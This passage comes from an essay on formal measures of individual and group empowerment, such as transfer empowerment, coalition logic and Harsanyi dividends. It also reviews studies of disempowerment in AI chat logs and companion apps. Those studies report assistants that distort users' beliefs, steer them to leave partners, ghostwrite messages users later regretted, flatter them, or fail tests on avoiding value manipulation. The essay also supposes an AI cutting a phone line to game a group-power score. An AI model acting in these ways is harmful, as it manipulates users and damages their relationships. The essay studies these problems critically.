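They chose the weights by experiment to put the player's safety first. In one scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion does best to shoot the enemy or step into the line of fire. In a scene Salge and Polani describe, the transfer term leads the companion to follow the player into a narrow corridor. A companion that considered only its own options would stay out, because it would have less room to move there.

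They also describe a companion that kept out of the player's line of fire. It assumed the player was equally likely to take any available action, including shooting it. When the researchers made it assume the player would not kill it, the companion was less inclined to run away. The formula had not changed, so the difference came entirely from the companion's prediction of what the player would do.

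These weights would cause a problem if both characters could see the same door, because the companion would be indifferent between leaving the player in charge of it and taking over. If the companion took control, the player would lose 1 bit, the companion would gain 1 bit, and 1 bit would now pass from the companion to what the player sees. The weighted changes are −0.5, +0.2 and +0.3, which sum to zero. The game avoids this case by giving the characters senses that don't overlap.

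The same formula can also produce an enemy. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) gave a character weights of 0.5 on its own empowerment, −0.5 on the player's and 0.1 on its transfer empowerment to the player. When the character could push, it shoved the player off a platform into the surrounding lava and blocked every way back. When it could also heal, it still pushed the player in, but once the player was close to death, it healed them just enough to stay alive and not enough to get back to the platform.

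Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that a living player gave the character something to control, which added to the character's own empowerment. When they reduced the weight on that empowerment, the character let the player die. The transfer term had a positive weight throughout, as it had for the companion, and helped keep the character within reach of its victim. A bully has a lot of influence over the person he bullies, and may work hard to keep it. The companion differed from the bully in the sign on the player's own empowerment, which is an ordinary score for one person.

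Both characters are programs in small games, and the researchers examined a few scenes by eye, so these studies can't show how often either pattern would arise elsewhere. But one scene is enough to show that more influence between two agents doesn't always mean a better relation.

### Joint empowerment and group power

Transfer empowerment needs a separate calculation for every ordered pair, which means 999,000 calculations for 1,000 people. Van der Heiden and colleagues therefore also tried joint empowerment, a single score for the whole team:

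E(group) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

The maximum now covers every way the members could choose their actions together. This calculation gave Ana and Ben 1 bit for the heavy table and 1 bit for the lamp with two switches, so it includes the joint ability that their separate scores miss.

In one test, three programs had to spread out over three landmarks without being assigned one each. They succeeded in 80.5% of runs with the standard method, 89.9% with the transfer reward and 95.9% with the joint reward. The collision figure fell from 53.3% with the standard method to 13.3% with the joint reward. In a driving simulator, the joint reward cut collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that the programs avoided crowding because a crowded team can't manoeuvre.

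The programs trained together and could use one another's observations during training. People who have never met lack this advantage and may never coordinate as well as the maximum requires. The score also doesn't measure how a group makes its choices, so a couple who decide everything together get the same score as a couple in which one gives the orders.

Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar in a footnote to their axiom of Individualism. They say that one could define the collective power of any group by how well it can attain collective goals, and then base aggregate power on the scores of all groups. Single persons would still count, as groups of one. The natural formula would be

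I(G) = log₂ Σ C(G)^ζ

where the sum runs over the group's possible goals and C(G) is the group's capability to attain each one.

They do not develop the idea. A designer would have to list goals for each group and predict how its members would act if they shared one of those goals. The prediction could allow for imperfect coordination, which joint empowerment does not.

Suppose the designer treats each group as one more person in the formula for P. With ξ = 1 and ζ = 2, Ana and Ben each have −1 bit whether the lamp works or is broken and comes on at random, so scoring only the individuals gives P = −2 in both cases. The pair has 1 bit if the lamp works and −1 bit if it is broken. Including the pair makes P about −2.17 for the working lamp and −2.58 for the broken one, so the formula now correctly ranks the working lamp higher.

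The method does much worse with a large group. Suppose each of the 101 voters in the earlier example has 4 bits from private life, and the electorate scores 1 bit. Cancelling the vote reduces the electorate's score to 0, which lowers P, but raising every citizen from 16 attainable goals to about 17.4 would make up for it. The electorate is only one of 102 terms in the sum, and in a larger country its term would matter even less. If a designer instead multiplied the electorate's term by the number of voters, no private gain could make up for losing the vote. Choosing a weight between these extremes is a moral decision, and the footnote gives no guidance on it.

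### What a group can force

Game theorists can describe the power of groups with an effectivity function, which lists the results that each group can force. A group can force a result if its members have some combination of actions that brings it about no matter what everyone else does.

| Situation | What Ana can force alone | What Ana and Ben can force together |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy table | It stays where it is | It stays, or it moves |
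| Working lamp | Nothing about the lamp | It is lit, or it is dark |
| Broken lamp | Nothing about the lamp | Nothing about the lamp |
| Exit that lets one person out | She stays inside | Nobody leaves, Ana leaves, or Ben leaves |

The list distinguishes the working lamp from the broken one. It also describes the election well, because any 51 of the 101 voters can force either result and no group of 50 can. If officials begin to ignore the vote, every majority loses that ability.

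Marc Pauly's coalition logic, published in 2002, turns such lists into a formal language. The formula [C]φ means that group C can force φ to be true at the next step. Under one of its axioms, if one group can force φ and another group with no members in common can force ψ, then together they can force both at once. This rules out the error in Cohen's locked room, where each prisoner was credited with an exit that they could not all use. On Pauly's definition, no prisoner can force her way out, because another might try the door at the same moment.

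An effectivity function also shows who holds a veto, which helps with a problem that probabilities could not solve. If a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job, he can stop her on his own. A patient who needs an operation also depends on someone else's cooperation, but if any of twenty surgeons could operate, no single surgeon can prevent it. The distinction disappears if there is only one surgeon, and a designer would then have to consider what that surgeon may lawfully refuse.

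Forcing is a very demanding standard. Nobody can force a telephone call through a network that every other subscriber might be using, so Gray's objection to Cohen applies here too. In its basic form, coalition logic also gives only yes-or-no answers. A wife has the same list of things she can force whether her husband refuses one request in a hundred or all of them. Coalition logic therefore works better for checking which abilities a population has lost than for giving an AI system a number to maximise.

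### Harsanyi dividends

When a designer has scores for groups as well as for persons, much of a group's score may repeat what its members' scores already contain. The economist John Harsanyi's work on bargaining offers a way to isolate the rest. A group's dividend is its score minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

d(G) = v(G) − Σ d(H), for every smaller group H within G

Here v is any score for groups, and a single person's dividend is her score. For two people, the formula reduces to the pair's score minus the two separate scores. With empowerment as the score, the three main examples have the following dividends.

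| Situation | Ana | Ben | Pair | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy table, if each expects the other to lift half the time | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | +0.36 |
| Lamp that lights when the switches match, if each expects the other to choose at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Exit that lets one person out, if each expects the other to stay | 1 | 1 | 1.58 | −0.42 |

The pair at the exit has log₂ 3 bits because there are three possible outcomes: nobody leaves, Ana leaves, or Ben leaves. A positive dividend means that the pair has an ability the separate scores miss, and a negative one means that the separate scores count options the two people cannot both use. One formula therefore addresses the objections from both joint ability and interdependence.

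The answer still depends on what each person expects of the other. If Ana and Ben each expect the other never to lift, the table's dividend is +1. If each expects the other always to lift, it is −1, as though they were getting in each other's way, even though the table and the two people are the same. A designer who wants to use the sign of a dividend as evidence about a relationship has to fix these expectations first, preferably in the same way for everyone.

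Dividends for larger groups are also hard to interpret. Three people at the exit have 2 bits together. Their separate scores add up to 3 bits, and the three pairs' dividends subtract about 1.25, leaving about 1.75. The dividend for all three is therefore about +0.25, which brings the total back to 2, even though a third person makes the exit no easier to use.

With Heitzig and Potham's formula, the pair's dividend is +3 for the working lamp and +1 even for the broken one. The broken lamp's dividend is positive because Ana and Ben each lose one bit to chance when scored separately, but only one bit in total when scored as a pair. A designer could use only the difference of 2 between the lamps, or use a score that never falls below zero.

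Dividing each dividend equally among the members of its group turns the dividends back into one number per person, which economists call the Shapley value. Ana and Ben then get half a bit each for the lamp, half a bit each for the table, and 0.79 bits each for the exit. These numbers add up to the pair's score, and credit for the lamp no longer goes entirely to whoever chooses last. But the equal division is a convention, and it would give Ana and Ben half a bit each even if Ben had always told Ana where to set her switch.

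### Synergy

In information theory, synergy is the information about a result that two sources provide only in combination. If Ana and Ben set their switches at random, an observer learns nothing about the lamp from one switch but can work out its state from both. The synergy is 1 bit, the same as the dividend.

The two measures differ in most other cases, because synergy usually describes how people behave and the dividend describes what they could do. The simplest measure of synergy is

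I(A, B; S) − I(A; S) − I(B; S)

This formula has the same form as the dividend for a pair, but none of its terms is a maximum. If Ana and Ben each lift the table at random half the time, it gives 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31, or about 0.19 bits. If both always lift, it gives zero, because nothing varies. If Ana lifts half the time and Ben lifts exactly when she does, they coordinate perfectly but get the lowest score of the three, −1 bit, because an observer can tell from either person's action alone whether the table moves.

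In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed measuring redundancy, the overlap between the two sources, separately from synergy, so that one no longer cancels the other. By their definition, the pair who lift at random have 0.5 bits of synergy and the perfectly coordinated pair have none. Other definitions of redundancy can give different figures.

Synergy could help researchers study records of a team's work, for instance to find decisions that depended on the combination of two people's contributions. It would be a poor target for an AI system meant to protect relationships, since people who know each other well often act alike and so could score low.

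### Which groups should count

Twenty people can form 1,048,575 groups, counting each person as a group of one, and thirty can form more than a billion. A designer who wants to calculate a dividend for every group will run out of computing power at about twenty to thirty people.

Scoring only pairs takes much less computation, since twenty people form 190 pairs, but it misses some abilities. Suppose three people each have a switch, and a lamp lights when an even number of the switches are up. If the third person chooses at random, no pair can control the lamp, so every person and every pair has 0 bits, while all three together have 1 bit. The problem is milder for a committee that can act only by unanimous consent.

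The economist Roger Myerson suggested another restriction in 1977, counting only groups whose members are connected by existing links. If twenty neighbours live in a row and each talks only to the people next door, there are just 210 connected groups. But the size of the reduction depends on the pattern of links. If one of the twenty is a shopkeeper, and the other nineteen know the shopkeeper and nobody else, any group that includes the shopkeeper is connected, and the number of groups is still 524,307.

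One advantage of counting only existing relationships is that strangers get no credit for coordination they have no means to achieve. But warehouse workers on different shifts may share an interest and have no contact with each other. If the designer leaves them out, the formula will show no benefit from introducing them until someone has already done so. A worse problem arises if an AI system updates the list of counted groups as it acts. It could cut the telephone line between two villages, remove their joint group from the list, and record no loss of group power. To prevent this, the designer would need to keep lost groups on the list with their reduced scores, at least until it was clear that the members had parted by choice.

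Some groups have abilities that nobody else should want to protect. Landlords who agree to raise rents together have more group power than landlords who compete, and Heitzig and Potham's Neutrality axiom, if extended to groups, would require a formula to count this extra power in full. An inequality-averse formula would reflect any fall in their tenants' scores, but it would still count the landlords' agreement as a gain in itself. A designer could avoid this by choosing by hand which groups to score, such as households, unions and electorates. But the formula would then reflect the designer's opinion of which associations are worth having, which is the kind of judgement the axioms were meant to exclude.

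### Training language models on "collective agency"

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025), at the company Integral AI, avoid counting groups. In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, they describe an ideal in words and train a language model to write answers that fit it. Their ideal, collective agency, is the endless expansion of agency across space and time. It has four aspects: knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Benevolence means a commitment to increasing what others can do, and vitality means the ability to renew oneself and endure. They treat the four as inseparable and give each answer a single score.

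The model, OpenAI's small open-weight gpt-oss-20b, wrote eight answers to each prompt and rated them itself. Training then made the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. On 100 new prompts, another language model, GPT-4.1, judged which answer better reflected collective agency. It preferred the trained model's answer 87.2% of the time, excluding cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. In one example, a volunteer has to digitise a community archive using unfamiliar software. The preferred answer included asking the community what it needed and ended with a guide for future volunteers.

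*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) added interaction between parties who disagree, which the first method lacked. Two copies of the model Qwen3-14B received the same dilemma and opposing aims, such as cutting costs and buying the best. They had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed and rated the written result from 0 to 5, with 0 for any failure to agree.

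| Comparison, judged by GPT-5.2 on how well the answer resolves the conflict | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Trained alone, against the original model | 41.8% |
| Trained by negotiating, against the original model | 63.0% |
| Trained by negotiating, against the model trained alone | 72.8% |

These figures come from answers generated with some randomness in word choice, and the pattern was similar without it. Training a model alone on the ideal of collective agency made it worse at settling disagreements. Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that its proposals often fitted the ideal but were impractical, and that practice at negotiating corrected this. The negotiating model also needed fewer rounds to reach agreement, although the researchers note that a quick agreement may be premature.

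These numbers are ratings of texts, not measurements of agency, and they depend on which model gives them. When GPT-5.2 rated 100 of the results with the same instructions, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini in only 28 cases, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.24. On average, however, it ranked the results in the same order, and its scores were within one point of GPT-4o-mini's 82% of the time. It is also unclear whose agency the ideal concerns, because under the original definition an AI system should expand its own capacities as well as people's.

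A verbal rating can still account for things the formulas leave out. The instructions reserve the lowest scores for plans that involve coercion, dependency or domination, so a judge that followed them would mark down the character that healed its victim in the lava, however much influence it had. But a judge sees only a description of a plan. In one test dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The negotiating model recommended guiding the client towards telling the authorities voluntarily, and GPT-5.2 praised this as a realistic way to reconcile confidentiality with justice. Neither the rating instructions nor the training required anyone to estimate how likely the client was to confess to the authorities, or the prisoner to go free.

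## Existing measures in households and in conversations with AI

Researchers have so far applied the formulas for pairs and groups to programs, game characters and written answers. Those who evaluate development projects have spent decades using interviews to try to measure the power that wives and husbands have at home. Their work shows how well a score for one person can describe a marriage. More recently, researchers have begun to search conversations with AI systems for signs that people are losing control of their lives, but they usually have the words of only one person in each relationship.

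### Scoring women's empowerment at home

*Resources, Agency, Achievements* (Kabeer, 1999) gives one of the most widely cited definitions of women's empowerment: the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices gain that ability. Such choices include whom to marry and how to earn a living. Kabeer's definition describes a change, whereas empowerment in bits is a level at one moment. A woman who has always had plenty of choices may be powerful, but she has not been empowered in Kabeer's sense.

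Kabeer divides the ability to choose into three dimensions. Resources are what a person can draw on, including claims on other people, such as a brother's promise to take a woman in if her marriage fails. Agency covers making decisions as well as bargaining, deceiving and manipulating. Achievements are the results for the person's well-being. A figure for any one of these can mislead. A woman may own a field on paper while her brother farms it and keeps the money, or she may get her way in private while her husband appears to decide. Kabeer therefore recommends checking indicators against one another to see whether they mean what researchers assume.

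The project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI) focuses on agency. Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues built it with 13 agricultural projects in Africa and South Asia to help them find out whether their work empowered women (*Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)*, 2019). The index has twelve indicators, and a person is either adequate or inadequate in each.

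| Kind of agency | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic ("power within") | Autonomy in using income; belief in one's own abilities; rejecting violence by husbands; respect among household members |
| Instrumental ("power to") | Input in farming decisions; ownership of land and other assets; access to and decisions about financial services; control over income; work balance; visiting important places |
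| Collective ("power with") | Belonging to a group; belonging to a group with influence in the community |

In the original pro-WEAI, an index of women's empowerment in agriculture, a woman counts as empowered if she is adequate in at least three quarters of the indicators, or nine of twelve. *Project-level women's empowerment in agriculture index (Pro-WEAI)*, a guide from the international agricultural research network CGIAR, lists ten indicators instead. The data come from households that projects were already working with, so they can't represent whole countries.

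Several indicators concern relationships. To pass the respect indicator, a woman has to report that she and another member of her household, often her husband, respect each other, that she trusts that person and that she feels comfortable disagreeing with them. Two wives with the same options could give opposite answers, and neither empowerment nor individual power would reflect the difference. The collective indicators are weaker because they measure whether a woman belongs to a group, and whether she belongs to one she thinks has influence, but not how much power the group has.

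The work balance indicator counts care mainly as a burden. A woman fails it if she works more than ten and a half hours a day, and childcare she does alongside another task counts for half its time. This would help to show that an exhausted daughter needs relief, but not what looking after her mother means to her, which is the starting point of care ethics.

The index also compares the woman and the man in each household. A woman has parity if she counts as empowered or if her score is at least as high as his. Suppose a village has two couples. One woman is adequate in eight indicators and the other in six, and the same is true of the two men. If the spouses in each couple have equal scores, both women have parity. If each person with eight is married to someone with six, the woman with six scores a quarter lower than her husband, and the village's parity score drops from 1 to 0.875.

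The individual scores are the same in both arrangements, so Heitzig and Potham's axiom of Individualism would require the same total for both. Pro-WEAI gives them different totals because it takes into account who lives with whom. The difference is small, with the village's total falling from 0.625 to 0.6125, because parity makes up only a tenth of the index. A couple who confide in each other may also have the same scores as a couple who barely speak. But the comparison needs only two numbers and a record of the household, so it takes far less work than scoring every possible group.

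### What couples mean by deciding jointly

Pro-WEAI gives a woman full credit for many decisions she makes jointly, as long as she has some input. This keeps the index from treating independence as the ideal, but it makes the score depend on what people mean by "jointly". In *What Does It Mean to Make a 'Joint' Decision?*, Acosta, van Wessel and colleagues (2020) found that farming households in Uganda reported a wide range of practices as joint decisions. In some cases the spouses had not talked about the matter, and in others the husband considered his wife's ideas but kept the final say.

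Spouses may also disagree about who decides. *He Says, She Says* (Ambler, Doss and colleagues, 2021) compared the separate answers of husbands and wives in Bangladesh about who made decisions and who owned assets, and found substantial disagreement. Wives were more likely to report that they decided or owned things jointly, and husbands were more likely to report that the man did so alone. Interviewing only husbands would therefore have shown less joint decision-making and ownership than interviewing only wives.

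The share of couples who agree can make their answers look more reliable than they are. Suppose 80% of husbands and 80% of wives answer "jointly", the rest answer "the husband alone", and spouses' answers are unrelated. Both spouses would say "jointly" in 64% of couples and "the husband alone" in 4%, so 68% would agree by chance. Even when spouses really do agree that they decide jointly, one of them may have the final say. Asking who could block the decision would show whether one spouse holds a veto.

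The Relative Autonomy Index, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and James Connell introduced in 1989, is based on a person's reasons for acting rather than on who made the decision. It is part of self-determination theory, according to which a person who does what others want can still act autonomously if she endorses what she is doing. For its income indicator, pro-WEAI uses a short version in which an interviewer describes several people and asks the respondent whether she is like each of them.

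| The person described | Points if the respondent says she is like her |
|---|---|
| Has no alternative way to use her income | 0 |
| Uses it as her family or community tells her to | −2 |
| Uses it as they expect, because she wants their approval | −1 |
| Uses it as she herself thinks best, and could change her mind | +3 |

A woman passes if her total score is at least 1. If she says she is like the last two people, she scores 2 and passes. If she also says she is like the person who follows instructions, she scores 0 and fails. A wife who discusses every purchase with her husband can get the full 3 points, while a widow who decides alone how to spend her money, but whose only motive is to avoid gossip, gets −1.

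The index distinguishes being autonomous from being alone, which few of the AI metrics try to do. Like Frankfurt's test, it has trouble with the Deferential Wife, who may sincerely value spending money as her husband prefers. Requiring that she could change her mind helps only if she can judge whether she would act on a new wish.

### Signs of disempowerment in chat logs

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) were writing about autonomy long before chatbots became common. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers published from 1990 to 2022. Few of these papers defined autonomy or agency, and many used the two words interchangeably. Some emphasised people's independence and others their interdependence.

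Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, needed a definition that they could apply to one conversation at a time, because privacy restrictions kept them from following users across conversations. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that

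1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are not true to her own values; or
3. her actions do not fit her values.

In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs above protecting the forest, which matters more to her. Or it could write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

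This definition leaves out most of what empowerment in bits measures. A prisoner with hardly any options can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values, though Oshana would deny that he is autonomous. Deference is not disempowering in itself either. Sharma and colleagues mention children who follow their parents' guidance and adults who choose relationships in which they give up authority. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or live by her values, so someone who has a satellite receiver is not disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

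A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, regular requests like "tell me if I'm a good person" suggest a moderate rating, and systematic reliance on Claude's moral judgement suggests a severe one. Opus also rated four conditions that might increase the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

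Across 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Opus's rating matched a human rater's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the scale has only four levels and a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a mild one. In a separate test, the first filter wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

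Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development. They also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

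Many of these conversations are about other people. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common topic was what someone else thought or felt. It told some users to leave partners it called "narcissistic" or "toxic". For others, it wrote whole romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

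Users didn't usually object at the time. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when users had already acted against their values, probably because many of them expressed regret. It was above average when users had adopted a false belief, possibly because they had nothing to regret yet. A developer who trains a model mainly on immediate approval therefore can't expect it to learn to avoid these patterns.

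### Support and dependence over time

*Autonomy Is Not Friction*, a preprint from March 2026, replies directly to Sharma and colleagues. *Autonomy Is Not Friction* (2026) argues that autonomy develops over time and through relationships, so a rating of one moment can mistake support for dependence. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Some people stay oriented and able to revise their beliefs because someone, or something, helps them make sense of their experience. The preprint calls this help interpretive support.
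2. Whether such help builds or erodes a person's abilities depends on what happens over months.
3. A measure based on single moments cannot observe this change, so it will classify some stabilising habits as signs of risk.
4. Once an organisation sets thresholds on such a measure and enforces them, an uncertain judgement looks like an established fact.

The preprint calls the last step "uncertainty laundering" and predicts that the harm will fall mostly on neurodivergent people, people affected by trauma and others who rely on continuing relationships to regulate their thinking. It draws on clinical psychology, education and measurement theory. Its abstract reports no new data, and so no estimate of how many conversations Sharma and colleagues misclassified.

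The argument is still plausible. Two people might both ask Claude every morning what to do first. After six months, one might have learned to plan her own day while the other can't start even routine tasks without asking, though their first conversations might have been identical. Nedelsky and Meyers similarly argue that human relationships can build skills that a person later uses alone. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users, describes evidence about the cumulative effects of use as scarce.

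Sharma and colleagues partly address this in their definitions, which treat dependence and attachment as conditions that may make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. They claim to measure the potential for disempowerment, which they compare to the potential that exists whenever a patient relies on a doctor. They also acknowledge that they examined conversations in isolation, and recommend interviews and studies that follow users across many sessions.

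This answer works better for the definitions than for the ratings. Opus is supposed to rate the potential to distort actions as severe when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. But a person who finds planning very difficult may have good reasons to do that, and her actions may fit her values better as a result. One summary of severe dependence includes the statement "my brain cannot hold structure alone", which could accurately describe a disability. The preprint is right that a company should not restrict such a user because of one rating. Without the user's history, a rating can also miss dependence that develops over a series of conversations that each look harmless.

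### Testing what assistants do

The objection about snapshots applies even more to tests that consist of one question and one answer. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting in her environment. It tests 25 language models on six behaviours that might support a person's agency, with 500 simulated messages for each behaviour. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each answer by starting at ten points and subtracting points for listed faults.

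| Behaviour | What an assistant has to do to score well | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
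| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for the most important missing fact | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1%. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Developers have released much stronger models since then, but these results still show that an assistant can become more capable while becoming less supportive of agency in one of these ways.

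To check o3's scoring, 468 people judged 900 of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human judgement was 0.58, and a typical person's agreement with the average of the other people was 0.32. This suggests that o3 applied the criteria fairly well and that people disagree a good deal about which answers support agency.

The benchmark scores only the relationship between the user and the assistant, and the assistant does best by declining that relationship. If a woman asks whether to take a job abroad, an assistant that leaves the decision to her should score well, but none of the six behaviours includes reminding her that her husband may have to move too. In the tests on values, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the simulated users strange preferences, such as a strong attachment to palindromes. They avoided ordinary political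 and religious values partly because those involve trade-offs between people. This made the answers easier to score, but it also removed most cases where respecting one person's values affects someone else. They don't claim to cover every aspect of agency, and they warn developers against using the scores as a target.

### Harm to a person and harm to a relationship

AI companions are chatbots designed for ongoing social and emotional contact. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) records how a person relies on a companion separately from any harm that results. Its taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. It also lists 35 kinds of harm at three levels. Individual harms affect the user's own state or agency, dyadic harms affect a relationship between two parties, and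 social harms affect someone's wider connections.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations from 110 adults who had donated their chats with the companion services Character.AI and Replika for an earlier study. They excluded conversations that consisted only of fictional role-play. Three to five people labelled each conversation and kept only the labels that a majority supported. At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 conversations (63%), while harm appeared in 12.

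The first figure is high partly because the list of behaviours is broad. In 58 of the 72 conversations, the user treated the AI as a companion with experiences of its own, as when one user asked about its "life as a spy". Nguyen and colleagues say such behaviour isn't necessarily harmful, and recommend looking for patterns that recur or combine with others. The figures also describe people willing to donate intimate conversations, who may differ from other users.

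| Level of harm | Instances | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 83 | Negative emotions (37) |
| Dyadic | 33 | Dependency (19) |
| Social | 1 | Divorce (1) |

A score for the user alone could not record the last two levels separately. But the dyadic level includes the user's relationship with the AI, and 24 of its 33 instances are dependency or attachment. In the cases Nguyen and colleagues describe, users were dependent on or attached to the chatbot. The study therefore has a category for damage to human relationships but finds little direct evidence of such damage.

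That may be because the damage is rare, or because it happens where the chatbot has no record of it. Nguyen and colleagues counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI. They also tested whether three openly available language models could detect the reliance behaviours. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one model did so satisfactorily. None of the models found any of the five statements indicating that users no longer needed to talk to other people, perhaps because there were so few examples. A company that relied on these models could therefore miss one of the clearest signs that a companion was replacing human contact.

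### What one person's log leaves out

One user in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had discovered that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and the chatbot suggested that leaving might help him heal. The log contains only his account of the marriage, so researchers can't use it to judge how the advice affected his wife or whether she would have described the marriage the same way. Even the Bangladeshi couples, who weren't describing a betrayal, disagreed about who made decisions and who owned assets.

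Rules for rating conversations can also leave other people out. Under the instructions for Opus, if a user repeatedly criticises a colleague and Claude agrees each time, the exchange has no potential to distort value judgements, because the judgement was the user's own. This follows from the definition, but the colleague may still lose a friend or a job because of what the user does next.

Sharma and colleagues also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, reasoning that Claude should not empower people to do harm. If a man asks for help cutting his wife off from her friends, his conversation should therefore not appear in the results. The exclusion makes sense in a study of harm to users, but it means the rates don't measure how often people use Claude to disempower someone else. Sharma and colleagues leave that question to future research.

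Some effects wouldn't appear in any one person's log. Suppose a husband and wife each ask an assistant how to answer the other's messages. Each assistant is honest and helps its user say what he or she means, so neither log contains a warning sign. But the couple may be getting less practice at settling disagreements themselves. Similarly, a hundred tenants might each get good advice on negotiating with the same landlord and never learn that the others have the same complaint. No single log would show that the tenants could have acted together to refuse a rent increase.

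Experiments can reveal some of what logs miss. In work cited by Sharma and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues studied real conflicts between people and found that talking to a flattering AI made users less willing to repair the relationship. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests combining figures on AI use with interviews, since heavy use can be empowering or disempowering. Pro-WEAI is a model for such interviews because researchers can question both members of a couple and compare their answers.

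Following that model with chat logs would require more consent than researchers usually have. Participants in the companionship study agreed to donate their conversations, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that the partners and relatives mentioned in them did not consent. A wife can refuse to answer an interviewer's questions about her marriage, but she may not know that her husband has described it to a chatbot.

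## The case for keeping a score for each person

For a long time, philosophers and economists let one man represent each household, much as a chat log might contain only a husband's account of his marriage. Many feminists concluded that the remedy was to count each member separately. Theirs is probably the best defence of person-by-person metrics, because they accept that people depend on one another.

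### One man for each household

John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society. As Okin (2004) recounts in *Justice and Gender*, he described the people choosing as "heads of families" and expected them to look after their relatives' interests. The philosopher Jane English objected in the 1970s that this makes the family "opaque to claims of justice". Suppose every family gains if women do all the child-rearing. The heads of families would approve, even if the arrangement denied many women the chance of a career or a seat in parliament.

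Economists of the time also tended to treat a family as one individual, with its male head as the only rational decision-maker. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Reproduction and the Family*, when development aid in poor countries goes to male heads of household instead of female ones, less of it pays for the care of children. A household's total income therefore doesn't show who benefits from it, and a household's total power might not either.

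Sandel argued that a good family depends on affection and has little need for justice. Okin replied that justice has to come first because, without it, generosity and self-sacrifice are unreliable and can be dangerous for whoever sacrifices most. People can act from love at home, without tracking who washes the dishes, and still ask, as citizens, whether the usual division of housework is fair.

Okin also thinks that many relational critics misread liberals by taking autonomy to mean "atomism rather than self-determination". Someone who doesn't know which person she will be has to imagine herself in each person's place, and for real people that takes a good deal of empathy. Similarly, a designer can score people one at a time without assuming that they live apart. In Times Higher Education, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum complains that liberal thought "has not been individualist enough"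 about women and the family.

### Eight outcomes for one couple

Suppose a couple must decide which of two towns to live in, whether the wife takes a job, and whether the husband's mother moves in. These three choices have eight possible outcomes, so the couple has 3 bits of joint empowerment. The table gives each spouse's empowerment and their aggregate power, calculated from the two scores using Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1.

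| Who decides | Husband | Wife | Couple | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He makes all three decisions | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | −0.17 |
| He makes two and she makes one | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.42 |
| Each makes one, and they toss a coin for who makes the third | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 3 bits | 0.5 |

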